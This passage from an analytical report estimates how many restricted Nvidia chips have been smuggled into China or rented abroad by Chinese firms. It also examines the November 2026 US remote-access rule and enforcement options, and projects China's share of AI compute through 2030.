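Epoch AI then adjusts the reported total, assuming that reports are about 80 percent accurate and that investigators and journalists have detected about 25 percent of all diversion. A rough calculation is 192,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000 H100e. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

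Most of that interval comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI uses a range of 10 to 80 percent (a note in the study gives 60 instead of 80), which produces estimates of 1.5 million and 190,000 in the rough calculation. It based the central value on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities detect about 25 and 33 percent of cases, respectively. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. That reasoning is sensible, but it relies on analogy, and no data on chips directly support it.

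A low detection rate also makes the total sensitive to individual cases. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found only 86,000 of them. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling, Grunewald reports. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If none of the missing chips went to China, the rough total would fall by about 180,000 H100e, more than three times the case's own contribution.

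Newer allegations would raise the total. Grunewald cites a report in which two people said a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments into China of about 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion. That is more chips than in Epoch AI's twelve cases combined, though it is unclear how much the shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

### Estimating the market inside China

Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so vendors advertise and reporters can count them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 vendors operated that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The middle values of these skewed ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, or 120,000 chips in total. Some buyers arrange their own imports, and Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82 percent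 of the trade, which raises the total to roughly 146,000.

This is close to the earlier median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). Epoch AI took its vendor numbers and most of its sales volumes from CNAS, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. For 2025, when journalists published fewer vendor counts, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 vendors. Its resale estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

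Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the estimate based on missing chips. The published result is 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval and, because both distributions have long upper tails, raises the median. The narrowing would be fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates were independent, and they probably aren't. Supermicro servers, for instance, also appear repeatedly in the press reports on resale. The real uncertainty is therefore somewhat wider than the published interval.

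According to Epoch AI's figures, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production. Based on that figure, smuggled chips make up 35 percent of China's stock at the median, with an interval of about 20 to 57 percent.

The yearly figures are more useful for a projection:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 169,000 | 280,000 |
| Smuggled compute (H100e) | 159,000 | 480,000 |
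| 90 percent interval (H100e) | 64,000 to 419,000 | 189,000 to 1,289,000 |

The number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds while their total computing power tripled, because smugglers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI assumes that Blackwells were about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. This explains much of its disagreement with ChinaTalk, which assumed older models and estimated 312,000 H100e for that year. Epoch AI's assumption looks more plausible, because the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting both describe Blackwells reaching China in large numbers.

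### What trade statistics can show

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote in December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Part of their evidence is public trade data, in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

Taiwan records exports by where the shipment is going, while China records imports by where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese factory sends a server to Malaysia and someone then sends it on to China, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan. The gap between the two sets of records therefore shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but it doesn't show what is inside them.

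Much of this trade may be legal. The customs code also covers general-purpose servers, which the US does not restrict, and Tom's Hardware notes that the broader heading for computers (8471) includes laptops, tablets and storage equipment. Licensed H200s also added to the gap in 2026 because they travel from Taiwan to China through the United States. At $27,000 each, 40,000 to 90,000 of them would account for $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion of the gap.

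Prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments by the number of units and got $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. That is about the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips, and far more than the price of an ordinary server. The average value per unit jumped in 2026 and is now higher than for servers going to the United States, which suggests that AI servers make up an unusually large part of this trade.

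Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public trade statistics at $11 billion or more for 2026. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e, or about $17,700 each. At that price, $11 billion buys about 620,000 H100e. However, smuggled chips often sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and if the customs values include a twofold markup, the quantity falls to about 310,000. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 falls between these figures, so the trade data are consistent with little growth in smuggling in 2026. Larger growth is also possible, since Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

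A narrower comparison avoids the problem of origin and destination. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of trade between the two countries in 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole difference consisted of restricted chips, it would equal 90,000 to 180,000 H100e, depending on the markup. That would be 14 to 27 percent of Epoch AI's smuggling total for those two years, a large share for one route.

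### Converting gigawatts to H100e

Companies often state computing capacity as electrical power. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it used 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Converting such a figure into computing capacity requires knowing which chips use the power and whether the figure covers only the servers or also cooling and other losses in the building.

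Nvidia rates an eight-chip H200 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts and an eight-chip B200 server at up to 14.3 kilowatts. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H200, so it needs much less power per H100e. The table's figures include an illustrative 30 percent extra for the building's other power use.

| Chips | Power included | Kilowatts per H100e | 1.5 gigawatts in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
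| H100 or H200 | Servers only | 1.28 | 1.2 million |
| H100 or H200 | Servers and building | 1.66 | 0.9 million |
| B200 | Servers only | 0.78 | 1.9 million |
| B200 | Servers and building | 1.01 | 1.5 million |

The SemiAnalysis claim is therefore equivalent to between 0.9 and 1.9 million H100e. That is larger than Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000, but it covers almost another year of smuggling, because Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. Adding the 310,000 to 620,000 H100e that the trade data suggest for 2026 brings Epoch AI's figure to between 1.0 and 1.3 million.

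The Institute for Progress reaches a similar estimate. It attributes 22 percent of accessible compute to smuggled chips, which according to 정 is about 1.0 million H100e. A stock of 1.0 to 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2026 fits all three sources. However, because SemiAnalysis relies partly on private data, outsiders can't tell how much its evidence overlaps with the others'.

### Three paths to 2030

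A simple model is enough to turn these estimates into a projection:

yearly inflow = chips diverted × share that arrives

Both terms are in H100e, and no source measures them separately for the whole trade. For example, if 600,000 H100e were diverted and 80 percent arrived, China would receive 480,000, which is Epoch AI's median for 2025. The other 20 percent would be chips that officials seize, get stuck on the way, or go elsewhere. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, for example, identifies Chinese companies that offer restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in Russia.

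If the inflow in 2026 was also 480,000 H100e, China had about 1.14 million smuggled H100e at the end of that year. The table adds each later year's inflow to this total and does not subtract retired chips. Halving the inflow could mean that smugglers divert half as much compute, or that only 40 percent of what they divert arrives.

| Inflow from 2027 | Inflow in 2030 (million H100e) | Added 2027–2030 (million H100e) | Smuggled stock at end of 2030 (million H100e) |
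|---|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Enforcement halves it | 0.24 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Stays constant | 0.48 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Grows 1.6-fold a year with world output | 3.1 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year with world output | 18.8 | 30.5 | 31.6 |

If smuggling stopped, China would still have 1.1 million smuggled H100e, which would leave the stock only as they broke down or became too old to be worth the cost of their electricity. If chips stay in use for five years, those that arrived in 2024 and 2025 would be gone by the end of 2030, and about half a million H100e from 2026 would remain.

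The growing cases assume that smugglers keep the same share of American chip output, which is a little under 3 percent if American companies made about 18 million H100e in 2026. World output has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, American output would reach nearly 700 million H100e in 2030. Even if chips then needed half as much power per H100e as a B200, their servers would draw about 270 gigawatts. The 1.6-fold rate, an illustrative slowdown, is more believable.

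A constant inflow of 480,000 H100e a year assumes that enforcement reduces the number of chips smuggled, because newer chips are more powerful. If smugglers instead moved 280,000 chips a year, as in 2025, and the average chip between 2027 and 2030 were worth 4 H100e, the yearly inflow would be 1.1 million H100e and the stock would reach 5.6 million. Enforcement would have to cut the number of chips by more than half to keep the inflow at 480,000 H100e.

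The first three cases differ modestly in 2027. An inflow of 480,000 H100e is about a ninth of what the Institute for Progress expected China to gain that year before the November rule. By 2030, the difference between halving the inflow and letting it grow 1.6-fold a year is about 6 million H100e, several times China's yearly output under the weak production ramp.

### What enforcement can change

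Seizures have been tiny compared with these flows. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. In June 2026 its customs service seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, roughly US$13 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October. At the manufacturer's price, the two shipments come to about 1,400 H100e, or 0.3 percent of a year's inflow.

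Individual records elsewhere are similarly small. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth a total of $13.4 million in trade data from 2023 to 2025. It considers these figures almost certainly too low. Officials would have to stop large buyers to halve the inflow, since intercepting a few more small shipments would barely reduce it.

The Entity List is meant for such buyers. American exporters need a license to sell controlled goods to a listed company, and officials usually deny it. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on November 23, after stalling Megaspeed's listing for months, Rhodium Group reports. The listing can prevent further purchases, but it doesn't recover the $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware Megaspeed had already imported.

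How much listing companies reduces smuggling depends on how concentrated the trade is. If two companies handled 90 percent of it, as in Epoch AI's cases, removing them would cut the inflow sharply, at least until others took their place. But large schemes are easier to notice than small ones, so the trade is probably less concentrated than the known cases suggest. Grunewald also describes a recurring pattern in which little-known companies order and receive far more chips than they have an obvious use for. As long as sellers accept such orders, a listed company is fairly easy to replace.

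More export-control officers could help detect smuggling. The US had eight abroad in 2025 and planned to have 20 by the end of 2026, according to 정. If Congress approves the budget, there will be 65 by the end of 2027. These officers can visit a buyer's data center and check whether the chips are there, which is most useful before the next order ships. Even simple checks can reveal a problem. Grunewald points out that the servers in the Supermicro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand, where the buyer was based, has only a few hundred. No evidence yet shows what the extra officers have achieved, and detection will not rise in proportion to their number. Better detection may also make smuggling appear to grow, because more cases will become public.

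Nvidia's own halt on shipments is likely to have the fastest effect. The company reportedly told its manufacturing partners in November to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. According to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. The halt keeps chips from reaching China through these countries, but it also hits legitimate data centers, which makes it hard to sustain for years. If Nanos and colleagues are right that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, the halt would miss that source. If Malaysia's share of the trade is 14 to 27 percent, closing that route alone would not halve the inflow.

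Location checks would apply wherever a chip was sold. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains that the proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorized locations. One method is to send the chip a signal from a trusted server and measure the round-trip delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server there. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer.

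Such checks would mainly raise the detection rate. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. If those chips had reported their locations, sellers could have cut off the buyers after the first shipments went missing. The checks would not disable chips already in China, and it is unclear how many older chips could run them. If Congress passed the act in 2027 and manufacturers needed a year to comply, the checks would affect the inflow of smuggled chips from about 2028.

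Outsiders will struggle to tell whether enforcement is working. Epoch AI's interval for 2025 is so wide that both 240,000 and 480,000 H100e fall well inside it, so smuggling could halve without outsiders noticing. Indictments also come late. Prosecutors say that Supermicro servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, but they did not bring charges until March 2026, long after officials had put a hold on shipments to the buyer.

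Smuggling depends on demand as well as enforcement. After the US stopped H20 sales in April 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China within about three months, and Epoch AI reports that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall once the US lifted the ban. The November 2026 rule could raise demand again by taking away chips that Chinese firms rent legally in the same countries. If those firms replaced a tenth of their roughly one million rented H100e with smuggled chips over a year, the extra 100,000 H100e would offset about two-fifths of the reduction from halving the smuggled inflow.

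## Chips rented abroad and the November 2026 rule

Chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries don't count toward China's compute stock, but a company can train a model on them and keep the model when the rental ends. Rentals make up 22 percent of accessible compute in the Institute for Progress figures for the end of 2026, and 37 percent in ChinaTalk's count for about a year earlier. Kok and colleagues report that Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research, puts the share at roughly 30 percent.

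### What rentals add to a forecast

A large training run needs many fast chips with quick links between them. China's own stock is poorly suited to this because it is spread among many owners and includes about 1.5 million H20s, which are slow at training. A laboratory without a big cluster of its own could rent 100,000 H100s abroad for five months, enough for a run of 10^27 operations at 40 percent of peak speed. Those chips are a tenth of what Chinese firms rent and about 2 percent of the compute they can use in total, so losing a small part of the total can stop a laboratory's largest project.

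In the Institute for Progress projection, leaving out rentals lowers China's total by 22 percent at the end of 2026 and by 32 percent a year later. The stock of chips inside China grows 1.7-fold during 2027, while accessible compute, which includes rentals, grows 1.9-fold. If both rates continued until the end of 2030, the stock would reach about 28 million H100e and accessible compute about 62 million. Two forecasts with the same estimate of chips inside China could therefore differ by about a factor of two if only one counted rentals.

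Forecasts that include rentals also disagree, with published figures ranging from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. Rentals could therefore be a minor supplement to China's own stock or several times its size. In comparisons with the United States, a chip that Oracle owns in Malaysia and rents to ByteDance can count toward both countries' totals.

### Which rentals need a license

Until November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centers in other countries from renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department's export-control office concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover cloud computing capacity, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But exports of advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary have required a license since November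 2023, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*. A subsidiary in Singapore that couldn't get a license to buy a chip could still legally rent the same model from a nearby data center.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows this gap by controlling the chips instead of the cloud service. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places, including the Singapore subsidiary. If a data center takes on such customers only after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs the license.

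A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the January 2026 rule. That equals about 760 H100s or H200s but only about 200 B300s, because TPP counts the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, those 200 B300s equal about 460 H100e, so the limit allows less 8-bit computing power as data centers switch to newer chips.

The 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model would take about five months on 760 H100s, so Chinese firms can still rent enough chips for a run of that size without a license. A run of 10^27 operations would take more than 50 years on the same chips.

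Splitting a large rental across several sites doesn't avoid the limit if the sites work together. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centers count as one when a network lets them share resources and balance work as a single system. If the limit applies to all of a site's Chinese customers combined, as the firm's description suggests, renting a million H100e while keeping each site under the limit would take more than 1,300 separate sites. Chinese firms could use these sites to serve users, but not to train one large model.

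The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows, because the bureau considers them less of a security threat. The exemption could matter a good deal to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It also creates an enforcement problem, because the chips that run a recommender can train a language model too, and the data center would have to find out which its customer is doing.

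### Deadlines, five countries and foreign factories

Data centers that already provided large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for one that plans to run its current chips until they wear out. Existing rentals can continue until the deadline, so a projection for the end of 2026 should still count them.

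The bureau chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for the separate license requirement on shipments because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The exemption for companies with US headquarters depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only the requirement for the five countries, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a license to rent more than the limit to Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and the bureau is considering import restrictions and other penalties for governments that tolerate evasion.

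The rule also requires foreign factories that make or package advanced chips to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to show this when the designer or its parent company is based in a country that needs a license for AI chips. That makes it harder to repeat Huawei's purchase of 2.9 million dies from TSMC. In a projection, this effect belongs with Chinese-designed chips, not with the loss of rentals.

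The rule could still change. It is an interim final rule, which took effect at once but is open to public comment until January 19, 2027. Unusually, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new term for AI. It is therefore hard to predict from the bureau's past practice how freely officials will grant licenses.

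### Subtracting rentals from the baseline

The Institute for Progress baseline for the end of 2027 is 8.8 million H100e, including 2.8 million rented abroad. Removing all the rented compute leaves 6.0 million, 32 percent less. That is still 30 percent more than a year earlier, so the rule would have slowed the growth of China's compute without reversing it. Of the 2.8 million, about 1.0 million was already in use at the time of the rule and 1.8 million was growth planned for 2027. The table shows several outcomes, and every row except the last holds the other channels at the institute's figures.

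| Outcome for rentals | Rented at end of 2027 (million H100e) | Total accessible (million H100e) | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no rule | 2.8 | 8.8 | none |
| Existing rentals continue, half of planned growth happens | 1.9 | 7.9 | −10% |
| Existing rentals continue, no growth | 1.0 | 7.0 | −20% |
| Half of existing rentals end, no growth | 0.5 | 6.5 | −26% |
| All rentals end | 0 | 6.0 | −32% |
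| All rentals end and smuggling halves | 0 | about 5.8 | −35% |

The loss may be smaller than 2.8 million, in part because officials could grant licenses. They will review applications case by case, the same standard under which the US licensed up to a million H200s for China in 2026. A few large approvals would preserve much of the planned growth.

Chinese firms can also move their computing to the United States. The license requirement applies when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A firm that moved a cluster from Johor to Texas would lose no compute. New sites need power and time to build, so this route would probably preserve more compute in 2028 than in 2027.

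Chips from outside the United States offer only limited help. US export law also applies to foreign-made chips if their makers use enough American technology, and under the November rule it continues to apply worldwide. Data centers abroad could install Huawei chips instead, but Huawei already sells everything it can make, so sending a chip to Malaysia leaves one fewer for China and doesn't change the total.

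Evasion would also reduce the loss. The rule covers indirect access, so a Chinese firm can't legally avoid it by renting through a foreign intermediary, but the license requirement depends on what the seller knows about the customer. If China kept access to a tenth of the 2.8 million H100e through intermediaries and false claims about recommender systems, it would retain 280,000 H100e, about equal to the low end of estimates for its domestic chip production in 2026.

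Lost rentals can't exceed 2.8 million H100e in this projection, so any larger effect has to come through other channels. The table's last row assumes that licensing in the five countries also halves smuggling through the region and elsewhere, which removes another 240,000 H100e. The effect could also grow after 2027, because a data center that investors cancel now would have served Chinese customers for several years, and the institute's 2027 figure covers only the first.

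Beijing could offset part of the loss by admitting the roughly 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong, though Nvidia would also have to resume its sales. If Chinese companies could buy and install all of them, the chips would replace a third of the planned growth in rentals.

The most likely outcome seems to be 6.5 to 7.5 million H100e at the end of 2027. Planned growth is more exposed than existing rentals, because new clusters need new chips and Nvidia has reportedly halted server shipments to four of the five countries. Existing clusters are already running, and some of their owners may get licenses or accept the risk of future restrictions.

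### Early effects on Chinese companies

Chinese companies rushed to secure Nvidia capacity abroad before the rule came out, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). The rush may have pushed rentals at the end of 2026 above the projected million, but early contracts offer little protection from the rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18 that everyone in China would have less advanced compute, no matter when they had started leasing or building abroad. He expected the rule to affect training timelines for Tencent's next models, ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports.

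Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centers. Alibaba can afford to expand. Its capital spending rose 60 percent in the latest quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), and revenue from its AI cloud and computing services rose 53 percent. If it can't spend abroad, it will probably try to buy more Chinese chips, which are already scarce.

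Lenders and data center owners have reacted before the February deadline. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center meant for ByteDance. At the roughly $17,700 per H100e in the Supermicro case, the loan would pay for about 27,000 H100e, or 1.5 percent of the rental growth projected for 2027. Nanos and colleagues write that some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. Those sales could reduce Chinese customers' access for longer than the paused loan, since a buyer with no Chinese customers has no reason to apply for a license.

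Losing chips rented abroad would probably hurt start-ups more than Tencent or Alibaba. Benjamin Ho, an equity strategist at the bank Maybank, considers Moonshot AI and MiniMax the most vulnerable because they lack the technology giants' large domestic data centers and would have to rent from them. The giants compete with these start-ups and now need more of their own chips. A given loss of compute across China could therefore delay a start-up's next model by much longer than Tencent's. Ho expects slower model releases across the industry, with the effect worsening over the coming months. So far the only evidence is such warnings and paused financing, and it won't be clear until well after February which rentals have ended.

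Beijing was already urging companies to use Chinese chips before the rule, and losing rentals strengthens its argument that American supply is unreliable. But domestic chips can't quickly replace the lost rentals. Even the upper estimate for Huawei's 2026 output, about 600,000 H100e, is a third of the rental growth Chinese firms had expected for 2027.

### Steering Chinese customers to American clouds

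Washington could direct the rentals to American cloud companies instead of trying to end them. The rule already favors these companies because they can import chips into the five countries without the license that local operators need. Officials could go further by approving Chinese customers only when they rent from American providers.

Renting chips to China would give the US more control than selling them. If American companies rented China a million H200s and the US reversed the policy in 2029, Washington could end the contracts, which would cut China's accessible compute by a million H100e and let the providers offer the chips to other customers. Had China bought the chips, it would keep them. American providers also know who pays for each cluster and how long it runs, and US officials can inspect them more easily than they can inspect an operator in Johor.

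However, Washington can't take back a model that a Chinese company has already trained. A company could finish a five-month training run on 100,000 H100s before officials decided the rental was a mistake. Washington has more control over serving users, because that requires chips for as long as people use the model. A license could in principle allow serving and forbid large training runs, but an American provider would then have to monitor its own paying customers closely.

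Serving users has strategic value too. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread, which benefits the competitors of American developers. Steering more Chinese demand to American clouds would strengthen this effect. The November rule does little to limit it because the rule depends on where the customer is based, and a European company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on rented American chips is not a Chinese customer.

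Chinese companies may also refuse to rely on a service that Washington can switch off. After the reversals on the H20 and the sudden end of unlicensed rentals, they would have good reason to treat American clouds as temporary and keep building their own supply. On balance, steering them toward licensed rentals on American clouds makes sense for serving users but is a poor way to control training. It is still less risky than selling them the same chips outright. Rhodium Group expects US policy to settle between dealmaking and strict enforcement, which leaves room for such rentals.

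This policy would depend on a control that Washington doesn't yet have over data centers inside the United States. The November rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't apply to chips that stay in the country. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would give officials authority over remote access, so they could probably restrict rentals of these chips too. If the bill lapses when this Congress ends in January, Chinese firms will have more time to move their rentals to the United States.

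## Combined scenarios to 2030 and China's share of world compute

In December 2026, Rhodium Group combined the channels in two scenarios that run to 2030. In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies can rent compute from the large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress firmly enforce controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licenses.

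Rhodium Group measures the gap as the ratio of the US installed base to all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the transactional scenario, the gap peaks at 7x in 2027. It then falls to 5x by 2030 if Chinese chip production expands weakly, or to 3x if it expands strongly. In the strict scenario, the gap doubles from 6x to 12x in 2027. By 2030, it rises to 17x if production expands weakly, or falls to 5x if it expands strongly.

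Rhodium Group thinks neither policy is coherent unless smuggling and unregulated rentals end, so even the transactional scenario is tighter than the rules before November 2026. It expects an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because Washington worries about Chinese retaliation and Trump's technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) estimates that in 2027 Chinese factories could make enough processor dies for about 1.2 million Ascend chips if yields were very poor and Ascends got a quarter of the country's 7-nanometer capacity. If half the dies worked and Ascends got half the capacity, there would be enough for more than 6 million. Capacity accounts for a factor of two in this fivefold difference and yield for the rest, so the low case implies a yield of about 20 percent. At half an H100e per chip, the range is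 0.6 to 3 million H100e, though a memory shortage could keep the number of finished chips far below the upper figure.

### What the ratios mean in chips

The Institute for Progress baseline gives Chinese firms 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026. Applying Rhodium Group's 6x gap to that baseline implies a US installed base of roughly 27.6 million. Epoch AI's country shares imply a similar figure. They put the United States at about 13 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the Institute for Progress expected it to gain another 13.3 million in 2026, for a total of about 26.3 million.

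In the institute's baseline, Chinese firms have 8.8 million H100e at the end of 2027. At a gap of 7x, the United States would have about 62 million, 2.2 times as much as a year earlier. If the US total is the same in the strict scenario, a gap of 12x leaves Chinese firms with about 5.1 million, which is 3.7 million less than in the baseline but slightly more than they had at the end of 2026.

The 5.1 million figure also looks plausible when the sources of compute are added up. The institute puts China's own stock at 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2026. If all rentals ended, China would need to add 1.5 million H100e during 2027 to reach 5.1 million, through domestic production and any imports that got past the controls.

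The weak and strong production ramps described earlier provide estimates of Chinese production through 2030. Assume that Chinese factories made 0.5 million H100e in 2026 and that their output grows at a steady rate to 1.6 million (weak) or 15 million (strong) in 2030. From 2028 to 2030, they would add 3.7 million or 24.2 million H100e to the strict scenario's 5.1 million.

| Strict scenario, end of 2030 | China's compute (million H100e) | Rhodium Group's gap | Implied US installed base (million H100e) |
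|---|---|---|---|
| Weak production | 8.8 | 17x | 150 |
| Strong production | 29.3 | 5x | 147 |

The two rows imply almost the same US total, so both of Rhodium Group's strict gaps are compatible with these ramps. Many combinations give the same ratio, so Rhodium Group may have used different quantities on both sides.

A US total of about 150 million H100e would mean growth of only a third a year after 2027. That is slow given that the biggest American technology companies are spending some $670 billion on data centers in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), but electricity may limit growth. The paper cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers worldwide will probably use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. If chips then need about 0.5 kilowatts per H100e, half as much as a B200 with its share of the building's power, 100 gigawatts could run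 200 million H100e. At its present share of 72 percent, the United States would have 144 million.

If American compute instead grew by 60 percent a year after 2027, it would reach about 254 million H100e by 2030. With the same Chinese quantities, the gaps under strict controls would be 29x and 9x instead of 17x and 5x. Rhodium Group's 2030 figures are therefore most plausible if power shortages or weaker investment slow the American buildout, or if China's strong ramp is larger than assumed here.

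### Why policy matters first and production later

Rentals can end within months, while new memory and chip production lines take years to build up. In 2027, the two production ramps differ by only about 0.5 million H100e, compared with the 2.8 million H100e of rentals in the institute's baseline. By the end of 2030, that difference grows to about 21 million H100e.

Rhodium Group concludes that domestic production becomes the dominant variable toward the end of the strict scenario. This is true once Washington has chosen strict enforcement, but Rhodium's figures suggest that the choice of policy is still as important as domestic production in 2030. The effects are easier to compare when each gap is expressed as China's compute as a percentage of the US installed base.

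| China's compute as a share of the US installed base, 2030 | Weak production | Strong production |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scenario | 6% | 20% |
| Transactional scenario | 20% | 33% |

Moving from weak to strong production adds 13 or 14 percentage points to China's share of world compute, and so does moving from the strict to the transactional policy. In 2027, the same policy change adds 6 points, raising the share from 8 to 14 percent. Policy therefore continues to matter as the effect of production grows to match it.

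The same table helps assess Jensen Huang's argument that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance. If Huang is completely right, so that strict enforcement guarantees strong production and a transactional policy guarantees weak production, China would have 20 percent of the US level of compute in both cases. If controls affect Chinese production any less than that, strict enforcement leaves China with less compute in 2030. The argument is stronger for later years, because China would own its chips and the factories that make them after strict enforcement, but would rent much of its compute after a transactional policy.

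Policy also affects which ramp China achieves. Rhodium Group estimates that foreign toolmakers still hold about three-quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment. But from mid-2024 the five leading foreign companies' sales in China shrank by 3 percent a year, while those of the top five Chinese toolmakers grew by 36 percent. A ban on foreign tools and servicing in 2027 could still reduce Chinese chip output in 2030, but the same ban in 2029 would probably have less effect.

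Whether 2027 or 2030 matters more depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether AI that builds its successors without human help would give the leader a decisive advantage or improve gradually. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts a crucial period in 2027 and 2028, when SMIC would still be catching up and China would depend partly on smuggling. On that view, the difference between 7x and 12x in 2027 matters most, and a strong production ramp would come too late. If progress is gradual, the outcome depends more on 2030 and after.

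A muddled policy would probably leave the US with 8 to 10 times as much AI compute as China at the end of 2027. The low end assumes that Chinese firms have 7.5 million H100e and the high end 6.5 million, the range that seemed most likely after the November rule. For 2030, the midpoint between the strict and transactional scenarios is about 8x if Chinese production is weak and 4x if it is strong. The 8x figure comes from averaging China's chip totals in the two scenarios, 6 percent of the US total (a 17x gap) and 20 percent (5x), rather than averaging the ratios, which would give 11x. Because the evidence on Chinese memory is closer to the weak production case, 8x is a better central guess for 2030 than 4x.

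### Carnegie's model and Anthropic's scenarios

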